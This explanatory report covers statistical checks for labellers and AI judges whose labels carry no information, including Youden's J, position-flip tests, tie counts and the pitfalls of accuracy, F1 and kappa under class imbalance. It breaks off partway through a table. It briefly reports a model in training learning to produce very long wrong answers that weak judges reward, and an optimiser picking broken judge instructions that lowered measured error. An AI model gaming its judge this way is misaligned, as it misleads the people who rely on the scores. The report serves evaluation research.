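# Quality control for AI-generated labels: detecting labellers whose answers carry no information

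## What a trivial labeller is and how class imbalance hides it

A label is a judgement about one item of data, such as "this email is spam", "this chatbot reply breaks the rules" or "this essay earns four points out of five". Developers need many labels to train and test machine learning systems. For a long time, most came from trained annotators or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the same work. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compares ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at labelling tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each of its labels cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the workers' price. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy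 Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) counts humans, pretrained models and fixed decision rules as annotators, and the same mathematics applies to all of them.

Some AI labels become training data for a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), panels of language models label conversations against long written definitions, and the labels are meant for training classifiers and testing detectors. Other labels serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the training runs in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also graded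 the finished model on one of the benchmarks. A language model that labels other models' outputs is called a judge. Collot, Fraser and colleagues note in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that estimates of how often a model misbehaves, which usually come from a judge, also inform decisions about release. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections to it.

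### Definitions

In a two-class task, each item is either positive (the thing one is looking for, such as a rule violation) or negative. A confusion matrix compares a labeller's answers with the truth. Each row is a true class, each column is a label, and each cell gives the share of items in that true class that receive that label, so every row adds up to 1. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) uses this layout. Ibrahim and colleagues put the true classes in the columns, so readers need to check the orientation of a published matrix before using it.

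With two classes, sensitivity and specificity determine the whole matrix. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the labeller marks positive. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the labeller marks negative, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Prevalence, written p, is the share of all items that are truly positive, so it depends on the items and not on the labeller. When p is far from one half, the data have a class imbalance.

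Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, combines the two properties of the labeller:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate

It runs from −1 to 1, and a perfect labeller scores 1.

A trivial labeller is one whose label does not depend on the true class. Raykar and Yu state this condition in terms of probability: the labeller has the same chance of giving a particular label whatever the item's true class. All rows of the confusion matrix are therefore equal. For example, a labeller in a three-class task is trivial if they give the first label half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, for items of every class. In a two-class task, equal rows mean that the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, so J is 0.

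By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is positive given its label equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the ratio of the label's probability for a positive item to its probability for a negative one. For a trivial labeller this ratio is 1, so the label leaves the odds unchanged.

The crowdsourcing literature calls a trivial labeller a spammer. The word suggests cheating, but the definition does not depend on motive. Raykar and Yu mention annotators who do not understand the labelling criteria, annotators who never look at the items, and bots that pose as people. The definition requires a true class, so J cannot be calculated for tasks that ask for opinions.

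### Three labellers and 1,000 items

Suppose a company has 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 50 break its content rules and 950 are fine, so p is 0.05. The company has three labellers flag the violations. Labeller A marks every reply "fine". Labeller B flags 2% of the replies at random, and one of its 20 flagged replies is a violation, as expected by chance. Labeller C reads the replies and catches most of the violations, but also raises a fair number of false alarms.

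| Labeller | True flags | False flags | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always "fine" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95.0% | 0 |
| B, random 2% | 1 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 93.2% | 0 |
| C, reads the replies | 40 | 95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 89.5% | 0.70 |

C, the only labeller that supplies any information, has the lowest accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. At a prevalence (p) of 5%, specificity has nineteen times the weight of sensitivity, so A's 50 missed violations lower its accuracy less than C's 95 false alarms lower C's. If the same labellers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, labelled 500 violations and 500 fine replies, A and B would each be right half the time and C 85% of the time.

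C's labels, however, are much more useful than B's for finding violations. B flagged 20 replies, of which one is a violation, and 49 of the 980 it left alone are also violations. Both rates are 5%, the same as in the whole set. Of the 135 replies C flagged, 40 are violations, or about 30%, compared with about 1.2% of the 865 it passed. If a company can afford to have an expert read 135 replies, the expert would find 40 violations by reading the ones C flagged, but on average fewer than seven by reading replies chosen at random.

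### Kinds of uninformative labeller

A is a constant labeller. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff describe human labellers who behave similarly in *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, where 33 Mechanical Turk workers rated how well documents matched search queries on a five-point scale. They classed 55% of the workers as proper, 21% as random spammers and 9% as uniform spammers, who mostly repeated the same one or two labels. The uniform spammers were right on 35% of items and the random spammers on 20%, which is the chance rate for five options. Three uniform spammers are too few to support a strong conclusion, and "right" here is based on the majority's answer, but their higher accuracy is consistent with the researchers' explanation that repeating a label helps when that label is common.

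B acts like a biased coin, flagging each item with a fixed probability q, so its sensitivity is q, its specificity is 1 − q, and J is 0 for every value of q. A constant labeller is the limiting case, where q is 0 or 1. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Raykar and Yu's random spammers with real ones in two datasets, where 15% and 19% of the annotators were marked as spammers. Most of these answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave unusually fixed answers. Raykar and Yu do describe spammers' labels as random, but their formula also covers fixed answers, which settles part of the dispute about how spammers behave.

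A coin can also look more plausible than an honest labeller. In the example, a coin that flags 5% of the replies at random, matching the true share of violations, has an expected accuracy of 90.5%, still higher than C's. It also flags about the right number of replies, whereas C flags 13.5% of them.

Vuurens and colleagues put another 9% of their workers in a semi-random group, who seemed to answer some questions properly and guess at the rest. A labeller that reads half of the replies as carefully as C and marks the other half "fine" would make, on average, 20 true and 47.5 false flags. Its J would be 0.35, half of C's, but its accuracy would be about 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for C. Paying or selecting labellers by accuracy on data like these therefore rewards them for skipping work.

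A labeller that follows a surface feature is harder to classify. Its answers vary from item to item and are perfectly consistent, but they track something other than the question, such as which of two responses came first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, judges compared pairs of responses in both orders. They chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. If the order is random, position has no connection with quality, and a labeller that goes by position alone is trivial. Length, however, can carry information. Human raters in *PRIMEAPE* preferred the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, so a rule that always picks the longer one would reach a J of about 0.20, provided that long responses are equally common in both positions (own calculation). Length stops being informative if it no longer correlates with the raters'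 preferences. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns that weaker judges may pass very long wrong answers as correct, and a model in training can learn to produce them.

An inverted labeller has a negative J: it flags fine items at a higher rate than violations. Raykar and Yu call such annotators malicious, but the cause can also be a swapped code, such as using 1 for "fine" where the instructions meant "violation". If C made this mistake, its sensitivity would be 0.20, its specificity 0.10 and its J −0.70. Reversing every label would restore C's original labels, so its answers would still carry information. No such repair exists for A and B, which have a J of 0. Strong inversion is easy to notice, since C's accuracy would drop to 10.5%, but slight inversion is hard to tell from chance. A labeller that flags 20 fine replies and no violations has a J of about −0.02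 and an accuracy of 93%, and flagging 20 replies at random would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

### Triviality without intent

Automated labellers have no financial incentive to skip work, but some are still nearly trivial. The simplest cause is that the task is too hard for them. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), language models judged pairs of creative texts with known human preferences, and their mean accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The weakness is easy to see in this case because a comparison of two texts has no rare class, so there is no class imbalance to hide it.

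A tendency to approve is less visible. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, as a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. They changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. When one or two of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. When three were acceptances, it rose to 86.0% on one dataset, where humans accepted 56.5%.

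In their data, humans accepted 113 of 200 answers and rejected 87. The judge with the approving prompt accepted 106 of the 113 and 66 of the 87. With "accept" as the positive class, its sensitivity is 0.94, its specificity is 0.24 and its J is 0.18 (own calculation). This judge is close to a constant labeller, yet the same rates would yield an accuracy of about 90% on a dataset where 95% of the answers deserve acceptance.

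The prompt was only part of the problem. One of the balanced example sets produced a J of 0.17 with no excess approval, and the other sets reached only 0.30 and 0.36 (own calculation). The judge was weak throughout, and the approving examples mainly changed which errors it made. The size of the jump is uncertain because the approving set also contained a different mix of question types, and only one such set was available for each dataset. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and others that gives some support for the direction of the effect. In that work, judges accepted valid outputs at high rates but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

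Brief instructions can have a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 81.3% of the judges' errors were lenient under the basic prompt, compared with 52.4% under a long prompt with more context. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 96.6% with the basic prompt and 96.0% with the long one.

Sometimes the software around the judge causes the problem. To save computing time, many evaluation programs never let the judge write out its answer. They read the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to its first token, the first word or piece of a word it would produce. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs of responses on which a judge would not have opened with a verdict. Verdicts read from the first token mostly favoured whichever response came first, and 89.7% of them flipped when the two responses changed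 places, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. On those pairs, the shortcut brought a mediocre judge close to choosing by position alone, yet measured accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten test conditions.

### Human labellers who use models

These failures of automated judges also matter to anyone who hires crowd workers, because they use language models too. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used them on one summarisation task, a type of task that tempts workers to do so. Direct observation gives a much lower figure for ordinary work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930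 of their submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. This estimate may be raised by the fact that all 408 used ChatGPT weekly, though leaving out other AI services lowers it. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of German Prolific respondents reported using AI to write responses or pick multiple-choice answers.

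About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers, the form that most labels take. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such answers contain almost no prose for software that detects machine-written text to analyse. The paper groups workers who copy a model's answers with workers who answer at random, because neither adds any judgement of their own. Under the definition above, however, random answers have a J of 0, while copied answers have the same J as the model. On some tasks, if the results of Gilardi and colleagues carry over, the model's J is higher than the worker's own. A company that pays ten workers for independent opinions may therefore receive one chatbot's opinion ten times, from people who each look like a good labeller.

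## First checks on the raw labels

A company can find some labellers whose answers carry no information before it has an answer key (a set of items with known correct labels). It can count how often a labeller gives each answer. It can also ask the same question twice, swap the order of two responses, or edit an item, and see whether the label changes. These checks take little work, but passing most of them does not show that a labeller is good.

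### Unparseable outputs and default values

With an automated judge, it makes sense to check first whether the recorded labels are the ones the judge gave. A judge writes text, and a program called a parser extracts the label. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists how this step failed for seven judges that had to give a whole-number score. For each judge, more than half of the failures were scores given in words or answers cut off by the length limit before the score. A judge can also return correctly formatted but empty output, which is harder to notice, according to *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026).

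Software often replaces a missing label with a default value, and each replacement acts like an answer from a constant labeller. If the parser fails on some of labeller C's outputs and the software records "fine" for them, C's J falls but its accuracy rises, just as if C had skipped those replies.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of software code closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system therefore selected the broken instructions, and only a human audit caught the mistake.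 This is one engineer's account of an in-house system, but it matches the example in which labeller A had a higher accuracy than labeller C.

Defaults can corrupt human labels too. In another of Wahi's cases, import software recorded contract clauses as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

Leaving out outputs that fail to parse can also mislead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and 30 of its outputs did not parse. With a pass mark of five points, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the other 180 answers. Over all 210, it was right on 85.2% if an unparsed output counts as a fail grade, and 79.5% if it counts as a wrong decision. The failures were concentrated in two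 of the fifteen questions, which each lost all 14 answers. The gap can be much wider for models under test. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), one model scored 27.38 on the 17% of its outputs that parsed, but 4.64 when the rest counted as zero.

It is therefore useful to publish the failure rate, the default value and the result under the best and worst assumptions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this for the rate at which judges change their verdicts. Its lower bound leaves failures out and its upper bound counts every failure as a change. The choice matters for one judge, Gemini-Flash, which returned malformed output in 153 of 735 test pairs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts unreadable verdicts as safety failures, but reports none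 among 72,620 judged outputs.

### Label shares and entropy

Once the labels are known to be genuine, the company can count how often each labeller uses each one. Entropy summarises these counts in a single number:

H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Here qₖ is the share of the labeller's answers that are label k, and a label the labeller never uses adds nothing to H. With two labels, H runs from 0 bits for a constant labeller to 1 bit for one that uses both labels equally often. The table shows H for the labellers of the 1,000 chatbot replies, with a few extra labellers for comparison (own calculation).

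| Labeller | Share flagged | Entropy (bits) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always "fine" | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B, random 2% | 2% | 0.141 | 0 |
| Random 5% | 5% | 0.286 | 0 |
| Perfect labeller | 5% | 0.286 | 1 |
| Random 13.5% | 13.5% | 0.571 | 0 |
| C, reads the replies | 13.5% | 0.571 | 0.70 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 1 | 0 |

An entropy of 0 identifies A as a constant labeller. The other values don't show whether a labeller is informative, because entropy measures how much the answers vary, whatever the cause. A perfect labeller has the same entropy as a coin that flags 5% of replies, and a fair coin has the highest entropy of all. Entropy does set an upper limit on how much information the labels can carry about the true classes. Only about 0.09 of C's 0.571 bits are information about which replies are violations, and none of B's are, but these figures can't be calculated without knowing the true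 classes.

A skewed label distribution doesn't show that a labeller is uninformative when the true classes are also skewed. If 95% of replies are fine, a perfect labeller will mark about 95% of them "fine". Given 20 random replies, that labeller will mark them all "fine" 36% of the time, so a constant answer in a small batch is unremarkable. With 100 replies the chance drops to 0.6%, and an unbroken run of "fine" becomes suspicious.

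That calculation requires a rough estimate of the prevalence, which can also be used with the share of flags to set an upper limit on J. If 5% of the replies are violations, a labeller that flags only 2% cannot find more than 40% of them, so its J cannot exceed 0.40. A company with no such estimate can give each labeller a random sample from the same pool and compare the shares they flag. However, the labeller that stands out may be the best one, as with C in the example. Low entropy is still a good reason to look at a labeller more closely, because human spammers often repeat the same answer.

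### Tied scores

A judge that grades on a scale can be nearly constant while still using several neighbouring scores. Counting how often two responses to the same prompt receive equal scores is one way to detect this. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, with each response scored on its own. They used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 and collected ten scores per response. The scores clustered near the top of the scale. Preferred responses often received more than 8 out of 10, and two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

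On the five-point scale, the judges gave equal scores to between 42.5% and 69.0% of the pairs (calculated from the published agreement rates). Llama 70B, which had the fewest ties, scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and lower in 7.4%. For InternLM2.5 20B, which had the most, the figures were 16.9% and 14.1%. When its two scores differed, InternLM agreed with the preference only about 55% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama. The ten-point scale halved InternLM's ties to 33.8% but did not make its scores more informative, since it agreed with the preference on only about 52% of the remaining pairs.

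Some ties are legitimate, since two good responses can deserve the same score. The preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people, so a judge that disagreed with them was not always wrong. A low share of ties does not show that a judge is good, because a judge that picked one of five scores at random would tie only 20% of pairs, fewer than any of the 12 judges on the five-point scale.

Ties can disappear from published results if researchers break them at random. In an example from Girrbach and colleagues, a judge that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on the other 50% would then have an accuracy of 65%. Publishing the share of ties next to the accuracy helps, especially if the scores will serve as rewards, because some reinforcement learning methods learn nothing from equal scores.

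The company can also check whether a judge's separate scores agree with its direct choices between the same responses. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that the two conflicted in 23.32% of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. They counted a tie by one method and a preference by the other as a conflict, and they attribute the conflicts mainly to the coarse five-point scale. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, reduced the conflicts to 14.89%. This check would miss a judge that gives every response a 4 and calls every comparison a tie, because its answers would never conflict.

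### Repeating the question

Asking a labeller the same questions again shows how stable its answers are, but it cannot detect a constant labeller such as A, which would repeat 100% of its answers. B, tossing its coin again, would repeat about 96%, because both answers are usually "fine". If C's errors were also independent each time, it would repeat only about 81% (own calculation). Raw self-agreement therefore ranks C, the only useful labeller, last, as accuracy did. A correction for chance agreement would expose B, but it cannot be calculated for A, which uses only one label.

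Scoring the same response several times helps find erratic judges. In the experiment by Girrbach and colleagues, the most stable judges gave their most common score for a response 70–80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40–50% of the time. These judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to a model's output. When most scores lie within a narrow range, a random change of one point can easily reverse the order of two responses.

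Some reliability statistics need neither repetition nor an answer key, but they are just as easy to misread. One, KR-20, measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. Zhu found a KR-20 of 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations of a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, the value ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the graded answers differed in quality. A KR-20 of 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the test set rather than the judge's reliability.

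### Reversing the order of two responses

A judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict each time it sees a pair in the same order, but its verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used both repetition and swapping in a study of 21 judge models and about 541,000 judgements, all at temperature 0. For 17 of the models, the study presented each pair in both orders and repeated the evaluation three to five times without reusing stored responses. The pairs came from MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons with expert human judgements, and JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct answers. Test–retest reliability is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when all runs agree. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when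 the responses were swapped.

| Judge | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Mean of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most stable judge on MT-Bench but also had the highest flip rate there. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were stable under both tests. High test–retest reliability is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge has position bias.

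Norman and colleagues also measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first response won. They call it severe above 0.10, and report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench. These values do not quite fit the flip rates. If every comparison had a winner, a flip rate of 18.9% could produce a bias of at most 0.095 under that definition (own calculation). Ties might explain the difference, since frequent ties leave the first response with fewer wins. The flip rates support the main finding without the bias values. However, the researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, which might behave differently without that restriction.

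If a judge's verdict flips when the two responses are swapped, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, unless the responses are equally good. On JudgeBench, a flip rate of 36.7% therefore limits a judge's accuracy, averaged over both orders, to about 82%. A judge that chooses by position alone flips on every pair, and one that chooses at random flips on about half. But a judge that always prefers the longer response or always declares a tie never flips.

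Keeping both original verdicts is important because a common method, which Wang and colleagues use as their baseline, records a tie whenever the two orders give different results, making a position-driven judge look undecided. The original verdicts also show whether a judge favours a position or a particular response. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 60 pairs of differently worded responses that met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both declared a winner almost every time. Llama chose the same position in both orders on 58 pairs, whereas Qwen did so on 32 and chose the same response on 27.

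### Edited pairs

The most informative of these checks uses edits that change the correct label. For example, the company could take 50 replies that it knows are fine, add a sentence to each that breaks the rules, and mix both versions into the labeller's normal work. The share of edited replies that the labeller flags, minus the share of originals that it flags, estimates J. C would flag about 40 of the edited replies and 5 of the originals, which gives 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A would flag none, and B would flag about one edited reply and one original, so both would score 0.

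The edits should not reveal the correct label through length or topic. For every checklist point, Zhu wrote a distractor, a sentence on the same subject that makes a different claim. In an answer about refrigerators, one distractor reversed the direction of heat flow. When a point was missing from an answer, its distractor replaced it 65% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so its J was about 0.90 (own calculation). Nearly all of its errors were approvals. In the refrigerator answer, it rejected the reversed heat flow but credited an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

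Edited pairs can also catch a judge that declares too many ties. Usami and colleagues first gave judges pairs of identical responses, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. Two judges made no errors on 102 items under either a neutral or a strict prompt, but a judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test. The researchers therefore added pairs in which one response was better according to the source dataset. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better response in 82.4% of these pairs under the neutral prompt and 58.8% under the strict one. In a smaller experiment, they built responses that met one to five more requirements than the responses they were paired with. When the difference was one requirement, the strict prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices from 94% to 50%, and the lost choices became ties.

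Some edits should leave the correct label unchanged, such as a paraphrase or new formatting, because a labeller that changes its answer after every edit is not responding to the property it is meant to label. The Judge Reliability Harness, a test suite that Usami and colleagues describe, includes both edits that change the correct label and edits that don't. A few items with no content are also worth adding, since some judges have approved content-free answers.

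Artificial edits may be easier to judge than natural cases. A labeller that spots an inserted insult could still miss a veiled threat in a real conversation. Zhu similarly acknowledges that the judge's error rate would probably be higher on realistic answers, because the answers in the study repeated the checklist sentences word for word.

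## Accuracy, F1 and agreement scores when one class is rare

With an answer key, a company can fill in a confusion matrix for each labeller, and it usually reduces each matrix to a single number to rank the labellers. The common metrics rank the three labellers of the 1,000 chatbot replies differently, and several put labeller A, which never flags anything, first.

### The break-even prevalence for accuracy

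Since accuracy equals sensitivity × p + specificity × (1 − p), a labeller that always answers "fine" has an accuracy of 1 − p. It beats another labeller when

(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) > sensitivity × p

The left side is the share of all items that the other labeller flags wrongly, and the right side is the share it flags correctly. The constant labeller therefore wins whenever more than half of the other labeller's flags are false alarms. Rearranging gives the break-even prevalence:

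p/(1 − p) < (1 − specificity)/sensitivity

For C, the right side is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, so A is more accurate than C when fewer than 11.1% of the replies are violations. A labeller that flags everything is more accurate than C when more than 81.8% are violations. C is more accurate than both constant labellers only between those two values (own calculation).

The requirement becomes strict for rare classes. At 5% prevalence, a labeller that finds 80% of the violations needs a specificity above 95.8% to beat A's accuracy. At 1%, it needs more than 99.2%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of the best constant labeller next to it.

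### F1, kappa, the Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of a labeller's flags that are correct. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals

F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false flags + missed violations)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with violations as the positive class and one with fine replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2.

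Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation measure how closely the labels and the truth go together. Kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, if the labeller used each label equally often but without regard to the truth:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between labels and truth, with both coded as 0 or 1. The table shows these measures for the three labellers, and then for labeller C at two other prevalences (own calculation).

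| Measure | A | B | C | C at p = 1% | C at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
| F1, violations positive | 0 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| F1, fine replies positive | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | undefined | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
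| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

F1 exposes A only if the company treats violations as the positive class. With fine replies as the positive class, A comes first and C last. Collot and colleagues point out that this is because F1 ignores true negatives. F1 also has no fixed value for a trivial labeller. At prevalence p, a labeller that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.10 when p is 5% and 0.95 when p is 90%.

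C has the highest macro-F1 in the example, but its lead shrinks as violations become rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, C scores only 0.54, while A still scores about 0.50.

Kappa and the Matthews correlation do better, because both are multiples of J. If q is the share of items that the labeller flags, the two-class formulas become

κ = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Matthews correlation = J × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

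Kappa and the Matthews coefficient are both 0 when J is 0, whatever the prevalence, so B scores 0 on both. For A, which flags nothing, the Matthews formula divides by zero, and software commonly reports 0. However, both measures still depend on prevalence when a labeller is informative. C's kappa falls from 0.70 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.12 at 1%, although C's error rates stay the same.

This makes fixed quality thresholds for kappa unreliable. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the widely used bands of Landis and Koch, who admitted that the bands were arbitrary. By those bands, C's agreement with the answer key is "substantial" at 50%, "fair" at 5% and "slight" at 1%.

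Balanced accuracy is the only measure in the table that gives every trivial labeller the same value and also stays constant for C. However, it weights the classes equally, so at a prevalence of 5%, one missed violation lowers it as much as 19 false alarms do. If a new version of C caught five more violations and raised 85 more false alarms, its balanced accuracy would rise slightly, but a company that pays experts to check every flag might prefer the old version.

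### Low kappa despite high agreement

Researchers often find that two sets of labels agree on most items but have a kappa near zero. They call this the kappa paradox, or prevalence paradox, and tend to blame the statistic. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for rule-breaking by coding agents, compares Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts with human labels. Kappa was 0.85 for one kind of violation and 0.37 for another, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds that were rare in the data. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the paradox.

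Rarity can shrink kappa but can't make it negative, because prevalence multiplies J by a positive factor in the formula above. A kappa of −0.01 means that the judge flagged the violations found by humans at a slightly lower rate than it flagged everything else. With so few violations, this could easily be chance, but the sample still provides no evidence that the judge can detect them. The remedy is to collect more violations.

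*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a similar case. Two sets of ratings for one quality of the summaries matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if one rater marked down one of 14 summaries and the other marked down two different ones (own calculation). The raters would then agree that most summaries were good, but not on which ones were worse.

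*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that kappa is less misleading than raw agreement. It compares the stages at which OpenAI and Anthropic models failed in 7,763 cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of failures for both were at the first stage, so 93.0% would match by chance alone. Kappa was 0.29.

Other researchers replace kappa with statistics that stay high when one class dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa for deliberately skewed validation sets. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendation, argues that AC2, a weighted form of AC1, is more reliable than kappa for skewed labels.

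When one class is rare, these substitutes can give high scores to uninformative labellers that kappa scores near zero. With two classes, PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, so it ranks labellers in the same order as accuracy. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives this term as 2π(1 − π) for two classes, where π is the average share of items that the two sources mark positive. As one class becomes rarer, kappa's chance term approaches 1 while AC1's approaches 0, so AC1 counts almost all of the raw agreement as genuine.

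A has an AC1 of 0.95 against the answer key, B has 0.93 and C has 0.87. Their PABAK values are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.79 (own calculation). Vach and Gerke write in *MethodsX* that AC1 can be positive or negative when two raters' labels are unrelated, whereas kappa is 0, and they conclude that AC1 should not replace kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 as less sensitive to skew. Both papers say that Landis and Koch's bands do not apply to AC1.

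AC1 and raw agreement can still describe how often two trusted annotators give the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because kappa alone could make judges that nearly always match look erratic. The full table of counts is better still, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it and see how many items were positive.

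### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that when the company uses a judge to compare how often models misbehave, it should choose the judge by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix of classes in the answer key or on which class counts as positive. It also ranks judges in the same order as J, the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between two models. Their argument applies to judges that label one response at a time, and they consider ordinary accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons.

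They illustrate the argument with two pairs of judges from their own work. In the table, the "sensitive" judge of each pair finds more violations and the "cautious" one raises fewer false alarms. Each pair labelled 1,000 items, of which 83 were violations for the first pair and 200 for the second. The last column, a measure of statistical power explained below, was calculated for this report.

| Judge | True flags | False flags | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | J/√(q(1 − q)) |
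|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, sensitive | 63 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
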